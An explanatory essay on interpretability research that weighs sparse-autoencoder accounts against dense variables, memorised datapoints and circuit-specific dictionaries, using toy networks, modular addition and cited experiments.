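Suppose a layer's activation vectors lie on a one-dimensional curve that winds through ten dimensions, so position along the curve is a single dense variable. An SAE with 500 features can approximate the curve by assigning features to short segments, with only a few active at once. But the later layers might read the curve along 100 other directions, with fine resolution where small differences affect the output and coarse resolution elsewhere. The SAE has no information about which segments matter, so most of its features would not match those directions.

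The network's 100 directions are sparse too, so the example doesn't directly support dense variables. It shows that an SAE can find the wrong pieces even when the network uses pieces. The network might also not use the curve. For example, a layer that rotates a plane will rotate any curve in it. A transcoder trained on that layer could divide the curve into segments and map each one to its rotated copy, although the layer applies the same rotation everywhere.

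A circle shows why SAEs divide curves like this. Two signed axes reconstruct every point exactly, with an L0 of 2 at almost every point. With ten evenly spaced directions and only one active at a time, the average squared error is about 3% of the squared radius. With 100 directions it falls to about 0.03%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a circle can slightly lower their loss by covering it with more features, each active less often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same pattern in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where each feature in a group responds to one region of a smooth curve or surface and overlaps with its neighbours. Together the features preserve the shape, but someone inspecting them one at a time could easily miss it.

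### One useful direction among several

A layer can also contain variation that later layers ignore. The usual example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². The output is a single weighted sum of the neurons, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

y = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

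For x between 0 and 3, y equals x² at whole numbers and is at most 0.25 too high between them. The table also gives the dot products of h with two directions perpendicular to the output weights (1, 2, 2).

| x | h | Output, (1, 2, 2) · h | (2, 1, −2) · h | (2, −2, 1) · h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 3 |

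The last two columns vary with x but have no effect on the output. Adding (2, −2, 1) to the vector for x = 3 gives (5, 0, 2), and the output is still 9.

The four activation vectors do not single out the output direction, (1, 2, 2). Their first principal component explains 95% of the variance but lies 36 degrees from that direction. The sparsest exact dictionary has one direction for each non-zero vector, in effect "x is 1", "x is 2" and "x is 3", and none of these is the output direction. The output weights give this direction immediately, as does the gradient of y with respect to h, which is (1, 2, 2) for every input.

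The right directions would be much harder to find in a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons and needed on few inputs. The groups of neurons overlap, so the output weights no longer reveal one obvious direction. An SAE might return several features for each function, all active on roughly the right inputs and all plausible to a reader. The result of each function is dense while the function is in use but sparse across all inputs, so a network can have dense variables and also use superposition.

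Defenders of SAEs reply that the extra features are at least active when the network uses x², and that a transcoder could recover x² itself because it predicts the layer's output. Critics doubt that an ordinary transcoder would recover it cleanly. Its features are also ReLUs, so it would have to combine many of them to approximate the curve of x².

### What would support or undermine a dense account

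Low rank in the downstream weights is evidence for a dense account, because the output of a rank-r matrix depends on at most r independent directions in its input, however many neurons the layer has. But superposition also packs features into few dimensions. The pentagon network stores five sparse features in a plane, and its output weights have rank 2. One critic of superposition cited the fact that low-rank approximations of language models work at all as evidence against it, and a defender replied that they work because of superposition.

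A better test is to set a variable to values between the familiar ones. If later layers use size as a continuous quantity, a value halfway between a cat's and a horse's should produce an animal of intermediate size. An abrupt switch from cat to horse, or no animal at all, would count against the dense account.

A related test is whether a network generalises to unseen inputs. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are the closest real counterpart to the animal-drawing network. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) trained them on faces at the extremes of an attribute such as smiling, and the models generated the expressions in between. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (2024), a small model still learned a two-dimensional representation after the experimenters removed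 about 10% of the data from the middle of the range.

How well a model generalizes depends on what its training data cover. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested models on unseen combinations of position and size. Accuracy on size rose from 46.3% when training covered a quarter of the combinations to 99.7% when it covered three quarters. But in a model trained on position and rotation, accuracy on position was only 0.8% for positions outside the training distribution.

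Interpolation is strong evidence against a lookup table of separate cases, but much weaker evidence against overlapping sparse features, because two neighbouring features at half strength can also represent the point between them. A network with such local features would be expected to fail outside the training range, but one with a dense variable can fail there too if its later layers have learned to handle only values within that range.

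A dense account would also be less plausible if removing its supposed variables made little difference. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve puzzles. Linear probes could read variables such as the path through a maze from the networks' internal states, but removing the probe directions had only a limited effect on behaviour. Removing SAE features did more damage on Sudoku and mazes. But removing the features the researchers ranked highest did no more damage than removing a random selection, so the SAE hadn't isolated a small set of important variables either.

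### Circles in modular addition

Modular addition provides the best-understood example of a small network with dense variables. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden units to do this with 113 as the divisor. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and learned to answer the rest correctly.

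The network represents each number as an angle on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n has coordinates cos(ωn) and sin(ωn), where ω = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going once round the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. To score a possible answer c, the output layer can use

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

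which is largest when c is the correct answer. With one circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so the margin is tiny. The network used six circles, with frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. If all six count equally, the right answer scores 6 and an answer that is off by one scores only about 0.16.

Six circles require twelve variables, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Rangamani calls the solution sparse because the network uses only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, but the variables are dense. The cosines are never zero, because 113 is odd, and a sine is zero only when the answer is 0.

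Twelve components of the output weights were enough for perfect accuracy, and the other components alone gave chance accuracy. The 12 components formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. When Rangamani fitted the corresponding projections of the final hidden state with sines and cosines of a + b, the relative errors were between 0.3% and 1.7%. Other training runs used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the output weights was always twice the number of frequencies.

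Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights. Accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher after the removal of any single frequency. Removing them cumulatively gave these results:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% (chance) |

A sparse account could instead use 113 features, one for each answer, with an L0 of 1. Their directions would fit in the same 12 dimensions, so the low rank doesn't rule them out. Unlike these features, the circles explain why the 12 components come in pairs and how the network handles sums it never saw in training. To describe the removal of one frequency, the sparse account would need to change the directions of nearly all its features. However, Rangamani did not train an SAE, so the experiment does not compare the circles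 with a learned sparse dictionary.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one set of features for several layers together. The researchers trained crosscoders on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, with a penalty that concentrated each neuron's feature weight on a single dominant feature. Reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. The researchers had expected the penalty to cause problems because each neuron in this network carries at least a sine and a cosine, and the computation needs both. The result counts against a description with one feature per neuron. A sparse dictionary that allows several features per neuron could still work, and the experiment did not test the circles as a rival dictionary.

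### Features with more than one dimension

A circle can be counted as two features, its sine and cosine, or as one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, like colour and shape in the four-point example, or never active together. A uniform circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other whichever way the axes point, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

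Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle to see how they represent such a feature. An SAE with ten features learned directions spread around the circle, with no natural choice of axes. They then trained an SAE with 64 features on two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. Grouping the features by the similarity of their directions recovered both circles almost exactly. So a sparse dictionary can help researchers find a multidimensional variable if they group the dictionary's entries, even when the individual entries are arbitrary.

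The same method found circles for days of the week and months in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about what guessing would give, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it to answer such questions. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's internal state to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

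This is good evidence that Mistral uses the plane, but not that it uses a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the model's answer depended on the angle. Seven separate weekday directions would produce the same pattern if the model chose the day whose direction best matched the activation. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed between Monday and Tuesday, which favours a continuous variable, but Engels and colleagues plotted those points without testing whether the model used them.

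Probabilities are another candidate for dense variables. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes small transformers trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must track the probability of each state. The three probabilities sum to 1, so their possible values form a triangle, and earlier work found that transformers encode this triangle linearly.

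Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared such coordinates with individual sparse features. He first tested his method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, and recovered all five sets of probabilities by grouping SAE features, with an average R² of 0.61 (1 would be perfect). In Gemma-2-9B, a group's coordinates predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single SAE feature in the group for 5 of 13 groups, in at least one of two sets of samples. They did so for none of the three control groups. This is modest support for multidimensional variables. Three or four coordinates have an advantage over one feature, and a comparison with all the group's features together would have been fairer.

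### Dense features that SAEs find anyway

SAEs often learn some dense features despite the sparsity penalty, and researchers have wondered whether these are side effects of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), using one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took the features that were active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace those features span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser features, dense features still appeared. The density therefore comes from the model's activations rather than from SAE training.

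Many of the dense features formed pairs with nearly opposite directions, which a standard SAE needs to represent a single signed variable. But the experiment identifies only the subspace that the dense features span, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not line up with the model's own variables even if that subspace is right. They also acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They explained fewer than half of the dense features they found.

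## The case for memorised datapoints

The object network in the four-point example has hand-picked weights, and each of its directions represents one whole input. Training can produce the same arrangement. Henighan and colleagues trained small networks on few examples and found that the hidden layers looked disordered when they plotted the features but regular when they plotted the examples.

The researchers were looking for a mechanism behind memorisation. A language model that recites texts word for word could store them in a lookup table with one neuron for each memorised sequence, but that would waste most of its neurons. Superposition would need far fewer neurons, and the stored sequences would never interfere with each other because an input can match only one at a time. Olah, one of the researchers, points out that no feature can be sparser than one that is active on a single datapoint.

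### Polygons made of examples

Henighan and colleagues used the ReLU output model with 10,000 input features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so examples had ten active features on average. They rescaled every example to length one and gave all features equal importance. Earlier experiments with this model used unlimited new data. Henighan and colleagues instead trained each network on a fixed set of T examples, with 50,000 passes through the set.

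When T was small, the columns of W, which are the feature directions, formed an irregular scatter instead of the pentagon they had formed in the original toy model. The hidden vectors of the training examples, however, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Henighan and colleagues observed this directly in the network's weights and activations, so it can't be an artefact of an auxiliary network such as a transcoder, which can introduce spurious datapoint features.

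When T was large, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995. About 99.5% of examples contain none of those five features, and nearly all the rest contain exactly one, so the hidden vectors of the examples formed a pentagon too. A plot of hidden vectors may therefore show a pentagon both for a network trained on five examples and for one trained on tens of thousands, but only the second network has five columns of W that stand out from all the others. At intermediate values of T, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean shape.

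The experiment's design favoured this result. Henighan and colleagues rescaled the inputs because examples of equal length are easier to memorise, and they chose a task that would show the effect in its most extreme form. They also had to tune the training settings carefully, and some networks placed their examples on two circles of different sizes instead of one. These choices seem inconsistent with Olah's later description of the problem as one that nobody had tuned specifically for memorisation.

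### How much of a dimension each example gets

To follow the change from examples to features, Henighan and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each training example occupies:

D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ = WXᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, and ĥᵢ is that vector scaled to length one. The denominator adds up how far every example, including i itself, extends along ĥᵢ. An example with a direction to itself gets a value of 1, and two examples that share a direction equally get 1/2 each.

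In a regular polygon with T corners, every hidden vector has the same length r. The numerator is r², and the denominator is r²T/2 because squared cosines average 1/2 around a circle. Each example therefore gets 2/T of a dimension. More generally, T examples that divide m dimensions evenly get m/T each, and the values in networks trained on small datasets were close to this.

An example dimensionality of m/T shows that the examples share the space evenly, but it becomes less informative as T grows. With 20,000 examples and two dimensions, m/T is only 0.0001, so example dimensionality has to be tiny whatever the network has learned. Applying the same measure to the columns of W shows a change more clearly. Five features jumped to large values once the dataset was big enough. These values stayed below the 2/5 expected in a perfect pentagon, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the combined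 effect of the thousands of weakly represented features.

### Two exact descriptions of one weight matrix

Two examples share 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 features on average, so only about one pair in a hundred has any feature in common. The examples are therefore nearly perpendicular. Suppose they are exactly perpendicular, with the examples as the columns of a matrix X and the corners of the polygon as the columns of H. XᵀX is then the identity matrix, and

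W = HXᵀ gives WX = HXᵀX = H

This choice of W sends every example to its corner, and it has the smallest sum of squared weights of any matrix that does so. Training usually includes weight decay, which favours solutions with small weights.

In the feature account, the same W is a list of 10,000 columns, one per feature. Column k is the sum of the examples' corner vectors, each multiplied by the value of feature k in its example. If a feature occurs in only one example, its column points towards that example's corner, and the column's length depends on the feature's strength there. If it occurs in two, its column points between their corners. The columns look disordered because they mix the corner vectors in many different proportions.

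Features that never occur in the training data add to the disorder. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Hobbhahn (2023) trained a related network on few examples and saw a rectangular cloud of columns around the origin. These columns belonged to unused inputs, whose weights had kept their random starting values.

Both accounts predict every output exactly, since they describe the same matrix. The datapoint account also explains why the layer has the shape it does. Perpendicular examples with no negative values cannot share any features, so each feature that occurs belongs to a single example. If feature k belongs to example j, let its bias be −c times its value in that example. When the network receives example i, its output for feature k is

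xⱼₖ × ReLU(hⱼ · hᵢ − c)

where xⱼₖ is the value of feature k in example j. The ReLU should return 1 when j = i and 0 for every other example. The closest rivals are the neighbouring corners, whose dot product with hᵢ is r²cos(2π/T). Setting c to this value silences them, and the recall is exact if r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)).

For five examples, this gives r² = 1.45 and c = 0.45, the same as for the hand-picked pentagon of five features. The network can use the same mechanism to store features or whole examples. Henighan and colleagues note that with infinitely precise arithmetic, the model could memorise any number of perpendicular unit-length examples. The table shows what exact recall requires as T grows.

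| Examples (T) | Share of a dimension (2/T) | Length of hidden vectors (r) | Bias factor (c) | Output for a damaged copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 6.8 | 45 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 22.5 | 506 | 0 |

The corners move closer together as T grows, so the network needs longer vectors to separate them. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at about 30 examples, so the networks with much larger training sets probably reproduced their examples only approximately.

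The last column shows how strongly the exact solution recalls an example after the example loses a tenth of its squared length (roughly one of its ten features) and is rescaled to length one. With five examples, the recall is nearly complete. With 30, the network outputs nothing, because the hidden vector is slightly shorter and no longer overcomes the large negative bias. A datapoint feature in this solution can therefore match one example and hardly anything near it.

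### Test loss rises before it falls

Henighan and colleagues trained four networks, each on a different random dataset, for every dataset size. As the datasets grew, the average test loss, which is the error on new examples, rose as the networks stopped storing examples and fell once they had learned features. Researchers call this pattern double descent. The rise is surprising because one would expect more training data to reduce the test loss.

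A network that always outputs zeros provides a baseline for judging the rise. Its loss is exactly 1, because every input has length one. The exact memorising solution should have about the same loss on new examples, which have little in common with any stored one. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, gives the peak loss in the original as about 1.01, which is 1% worse than always outputting zeros.

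Generalising helps even less here. All 10,000 features are equally common and important, so reconstructing five of them perfectly would remove only about 0.05% of the loss. Generalising therefore changes the hidden layer's representation much more noticeably than it improves the network's performance.

The rise in test loss also appeared in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied the number of hidden dimensions and the number of examples together, and found regions where more data or a larger hidden layer increased the test loss. In networks with four hidden dimensions, weaker weight decay and longer training enlarged the rise, while raising the weight decay to 1.0 removed it.

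The labels here contain no noise, because the correct output is the input itself, whereas explanations of double descent often involve noisy labels. Henighan and colleagues attribute the unavoidable errors to compression, since two numbers cannot fully represent 10,000 features. Rylan Schaeffer, who explains double descent using linear regression, also argues that double descent does not require noise as long as the best possible model of a given kind still makes errors. He adds that solutions that memorise the training data often generalise too, so memorisation and generalisation are not opposites.

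### Replications

Jermyn found the same sequence of memorised examples, disorder and learned features, but his numbers differed from the original ones.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples at which the polygons begin to break down | about 700 | about 100 |
| Examples at which features take over | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

A loss of 5,000 means the errors are roughly 70 times as long as the inputs. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could find the cause of the differences. The experiments therefore consistently show that the transition exists, but they don't give a reliable figure for where it occurs or how much damage it does.

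Jermyn also found that the biases were smaller than the weights for the smallest datasets, larger for somewhat bigger ones, and smaller again once the networks generalised. The exact polygon solution predicts the first change, since its biases are larger than its weights when there are seven or more examples.

Hobbhahn repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99, and saw similar shapes and the same double descent at training sets a tenth of the size. He also found double descent in a network with a ReLU in its hidden layer and in one trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. He concludes that the transition from memorising to learning features is regular and predictable, at least when the number and sparsity of the features are known.

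The polygons were less general than the transition. In the network with a hidden ReLU, the examples formed horseshoes near the transition, because the biases had pushed a circle into the region where both neurons are positive. In a classifier trained on 500 examples, the input weights formed a square and the hidden vectors formed a rose. That classifier got every training example right and every new one wrong, so it had memorised its data without arranging the examples in a regular polygon.

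The datapoint account is easiest to confirm in networks that were set up to make it visible. Hobbhahn could read the stored dictionary directly from the weights in the simplest networks, but he found no reliable way to do so in slightly more complicated ones. Comparing the angles between hidden vectors didn't help much either. One network had memorised its inputs perfectly even though its hidden vectors all pointed in almost the same direction.

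### When features replace examples

Jermyn asked what determines the dataset size at which features replace memorised datapoints, and the original researchers suggested two explanations. The network might run out of room to store examples, for instance because weight decay limits how long its hidden vectors can grow. Or it might need to see each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell the features apart.

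If weight decay set the limit, stronger decay should make the network switch to features at a smaller dataset size. Jermyn varied the decay, and the switch stayed at the same dataset size. This is compatible with the finding that weight decay changes the height of the test-loss peak, because the height can change without the peak moving.

He then varied the sparsity. Networks trained on features of very different frequencies all switched once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. The expected number of occurrences is T(1 − S), where S is the probability that a feature is zero, so with S = 0.999 the switch should come at about 10,000 examples. It came at 5,000 in the original experiment and 20,000 in Jermyn's replication, so ten is only a rough figure.

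Hobbhahn's earlier transition fits this rule, because his features were ten times as common. But he also used a tenth as many features, so his experiment alone cannot show which change mattered. Jermyn himself doubted that the number of occurrences explained everything. In networks with more hidden dimensions, the curves for different sparsities lined up less well, and the dimensionality of the learned features fell as the dataset grew further, which the rule does not explain.

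### Memorised examples beside generalising features

Real datasets contain duplicates, so Jermyn tested what happens when some examples appear more than once. Two or three copies made little difference. When he put five copies of one example into a training set of 30,000, the network represented that example with its own direction, which replaced one of the five generalising features. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network represented five of them and none of the generalising features.

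The network with one repeated example is the strongest evidence that a decomposition can need both features and datapoints. Its dictionary needs four entries that apply to new inputs and one that stands for a particular training example.

Jermyn estimated how many repeats an example needs by comparing how much the training loss falls in each case. Suppose there are N features, each with typical strength A when active. Each one occurs T(1 − S) times, so learning it perfectly brings a benefit of about AT(1 − S). An example contains about N(1 − S) active features. If it appears R times, memorising it brings a benefit of about RNA(1 − S). Memorising the example is the better choice when

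R > T/N

The sparsity cancels out. The argument ignores constant factors, so the real threshold could be a fixed multiple of T/N.

Jermyn tested this with N = 10,000 and S = 0.999, and again with N = 1,000 and S = 0.99. He counted a repeated example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1% of all examples. For larger values of T/N, the boundary lay close to R = 0.4T/N, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of copies needed. For small values, the networks needed more than T/N copies. For example, R = 0.4T/N would give a threshold of 1.2 copies for the network with 30,000 examples, but two or three were not enough.

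The results were noisy, and networks near the boundary sometimes memorised an example early in training and lost it later. Some networks trained on 10,000 examples with no duplicates briefly learned generalising features and then returned to a different solution. An account of a network's features that is right at one point in training may therefore be wrong by the end.

Olah treats the mixed network as a small version of a practical problem, which is how to tell whether a model has triggered a stored special case or met an unusual combination of ordinary features. He thinks the two are fairly easy to separate in this two-dimensional example, but that separating them in general would require solving superposition. A critic replied that it might be enough to detect that something atypical was active, without knowing what it was or which direction it used.

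### What counts as memorising

In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader questioned whether the small-data networks were memorising. The data can be described as combinations of N sparse features or as T features, each active on one example. When T is smaller than N, the datapoint description explains the training data equally well with fewer features. The experimenter knows that the N features generated the data, but the network's training data doesn't contain that information. On this view, the datapoint solution counts as memorising only because of how the experimenter generated the test data.

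The datapoint solution applies nothing it learns from one example to any other, but the feature solution has the same weakness when examples share almost no features. With 100 training examples, about nine in ten of the features in any one example occur in no other, so there is very little to transfer.

Olah replied that only the feature solution did better than chance on new data. He accepted that the datapoint description is a reasonable hypothesis given the network's training data when T is smaller than N, and that other data sources could look the same in a small sample but favour a different solution. He defended the experiment mainly as a model of language. A language model probably has features for particular people, restaurants and street intersections, many of which occur less than once in ten million tokens. Repeated text also makes parts of a huge dataset behave like a small one.

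The reply addresses only part of the objection. Test loss shows which solution suits the distribution from which the experimenter drew new examples, but it does not show that the network's solution was poor given its training examples. This hardly matters for describing the network, because the polygon is present in the hidden layer whether or not storing examples was a sensible response to the data.

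Another reader asked whether a language model that can recite a Bible verse has memorised it or learned a feature, since the verse appears in many documents and is likely to appear again. Olah agreed that the verse is a real property of the data. He uses "memorisation" to mean reciting long passages, without implying that the model has overfitted. In the simplest mechanism he can imagine, a feature activates when the preceding tokens match an exact pattern, and it predicts the next token. He considers this feature analogous to a datapoint feature because it responds to something so specific.

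One way to test whether a model has memorised an example is to retrain it without that example. Zhang et al., in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorisation by how a model's predictions change when a particular document is missing from its training data. This separates memorised documents from text that is simply easy to predict. The distinction mattered in a case from Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, where a model reproduced a training sequence word for word, but a version saved before it had seen the sequence could also reproduce it.

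In the toy network, leaving out one of five training examples should raise the loss on that example from nearly 0 to about 1, whereas leaving out one of 20,000 should barely change it. The test can therefore separate the two regimes without information about how the data were generated. But it can't show whether the small-data network stores examples or features, because a network that stored features separately would also do badly on a left-out example if no other example contained some of its features. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because removing one copy has little effect while the others remain.

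### Looking for memorised digits

Olah looked for memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, with 512 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, but its training examples are known exactly. Since a memorised digit probably activates some ordinary features too, he changed the measure to search for the direction in which an example stands out most:

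D*ᵢ = maxᵥ (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

A value of 1 means that some direction v picks out example i and no other. Most digits had similar values, but a few, which tended to look strange, scored almost 100 times higher than typical digits. Olah was tempted to regard these as special cases the network had memorised, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn reproduced the result in *More findings on maximal data dimension* (2023). He also applied the measure to the small networks with known features and saw the transition from examples to features. When he trained several MNIST networks from different random starts, the digits ranked similarly across networks, with rank correlations above 0.87.

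Other checks cast doubt on the interpretation. Hobbhahn expected digits that the network misclassified to have low values, because it had failed to learn them, but their values were spread across the range and leaned slightly towards the high end. Weight decay, which should discourage memorisation, had almost no effect. The most serious problem was that the curve of values looked much the same before and after training, and the order of the digits was nearly the same in an untrained network.

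One reader of *More findings on maximal data dimension* concluded that a shape already present in a random network is not evidence of what training did. The shape may appear there because D* is what statisticians call leverage, a measure of how unusual a vector is within a set, and a strangely drawn digit is likely to produce an unusual vector even in a random layer. Hobbhahn still thought D* captured something meaningful, but high values alone cannot identify memorised examples.

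Another reader proposed measuring digits the network had never seen. If they produced the same outliers, the measure would be detecting strange digits rather than memorised ones. Tracking individual digits could also make a comparison before and after training more informative, since a memorised digit should gain a direction it did not have at the start.

### Memorising without datapoint features

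Even a network that only memorises need not store one example per direction. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a network that learns a table of random zeros and ones, which has no pattern to generalise. Given a row and a column, each with m possible values, the network predicts the entry where they meet. The task is a simplified version of recalling a fact from a person and a property, such as the sport that Michael Jordan plays.

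If every row and column has its own separate input, each neuron computes

ReLU(uₐ + v_b + s)

where uₐ is its weight for row a, v_b is its weight for column b, and s is a bias. Over all pairs, a neuron's activations form a table of their own, and the network adds these tables to produce its answer. Two neurons are enough for this three-by-three case:

| | Target | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
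| Row 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 has row weights (1, 0, 1), column weights (1, 0, 1) and a bias of −1. Neuron 2 has row weights (1, 1, 0), column weights (0, 1, 0) and the same bias. Together they reproduce all nine entries, but neither represents a single entry. Neuron 1 produces four of the ones and neuron 2 produces the other two.

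Trained networks spread the table over all their neurons less tidily, using fractional weights and subtracting some neurons from others. They could learn an m-by-m table with about m²/2 parameters, or 2 bits per parameter. A 100-by-100 table, which has 10,000 entries, would take about 5,000 parameters, or roughly 25 neurons. The best solution built by hand reached only 1.58 bits per parameter, so adding up simple tables explains only part of what the trained networks do.

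The difference from the polygon networks probably comes from the data and the required output. In the experiment by Henighan and colleagues, two examples rarely had anything in common, and the network had to reproduce 10,000 separate numbers for each. In the random table, every entry shares its row or column with 2(m − 1) others, and the answer depends on a single weighted sum of the neurons. The network can reuse its row and column weights across entries and does not need to make each entry readable along its own direction.

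## The case that no single dictionary fits every circuit

Each account so far describes a layer with one list of features, even if the list mixes generalising features with stored examples. The fourth view is that different circuits in a network may need different lists. A circuit is a group of weights that carries out one piece of the computation. The argument rests on an invented network that, unlike the animal-drawing network, uses whole animals as well as their attributes.

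### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model represents each of 1,000 animals as a direction in a 50-dimensional subspace of a layer's activations. Fifty perpendicular directions span this subspace, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions. One of these might connect "furry" with allergies, and another might use the same size direction for animals, houses and economies.

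Let f₁ to f₁₀₀₀ be the animal directions and g₁ to g₅₀ the attribute directions, all of length one. The activation vector is then

a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ = s₁g₁ + … + s₅₀g₅₀

The animal values c are sparse because few animals appear at once, while the attribute values s are dense because every animal has attributes such as size. For an elephant, the left-hand sum is the elephant direction, and the right-hand sum is the same vector written as fifty attributes. The squares of those fifty values add up to 1, so a typical value is about 1/√50, or 0.14.

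Each of these 1,050 values plays a role in some circuit, so a complete description should include them all. But each of the two sums equals a, so adding them gives 2a. The 1,050 values therefore cannot all be coefficients of these directions in one dictionary.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some direction recovers each feature's value, up to a small error. The paper shows that features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. The animal network is an example of the converse, because circuits can read all 1,050 features but the activation vector is not their sum.

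An obvious repair is to take half of each sum:

a = ½(c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀) + ½(s₁g₁ + … + s₅₀g₅₀)

Splitting the vector between the animal and attribute entries reconstructs it but makes every circuit look complicated. The elephant circuit should receive a value of 1 when an elephant is present. Half of that now comes from the elephant entry and half from the fifty attribute entries combined. If the elephant's size value is 0.14, the size circuit gets 0.07 from the size entry and 0.07 from the elephant entry. The size circuit also connects to the entries for the other 999 animals, although most are inactive on any one input.

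One could instead keep the full values and halve the lengths of the directions. The values would then match what the circuits read, but the connections would still be wrong. Raising the elephant entry from 1 to 2 would raise the elephant circuit's reading only to 1.5 and would change the size circuit's reading even though the size entry stayed the same.

Suppose each feature has one circuit and the overlaps between animals are small enough to ignore. The animal dictionary needs 51,000 connections, because each of the fifty attribute circuits connects to every animal. The attribute dictionary needs 50,050, because each of the thousand animal circuits connects to every attribute. Using animal features for the animal circuits and attribute features for the attribute circuits takes only 1,050.

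### Two neurons that read the same four points

The same conflict appears with the four coloured shapes. Let the activation vector be (x, y), where x is the colour value and y is the shape value. One neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x), which is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones. Another computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. The table shows the input to each ReLU under two of the dictionaries.

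| Neuron | Signed axes | Corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | colour | red-square + red-circle − blue-square − blue-circle |
| Red square | colour + shape − 1 | 2 × red-square − 2 × blue-circle − 1 |

Some of the corner connections make no difference on these four inputs, because the ReLU would output zero without them. Once those are removed, the red neuron needs fewer connections to the axes (one) than to the corners (two), while the red-square neuron needs fewer to the corners (one) than to the axes (two).

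*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* suggests defining the features a network uses as those that give the simplest graph of the whole network, with one node per feature and as few connections as possible. Here the axes and the corners each need three connections, so neither graph is simpler.

With only two neurons, however, a less obvious dictionary does better than both. It has the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1), with the values x and x + y:

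x(1, −1) + (x + y)(0, 1) = (x, y)

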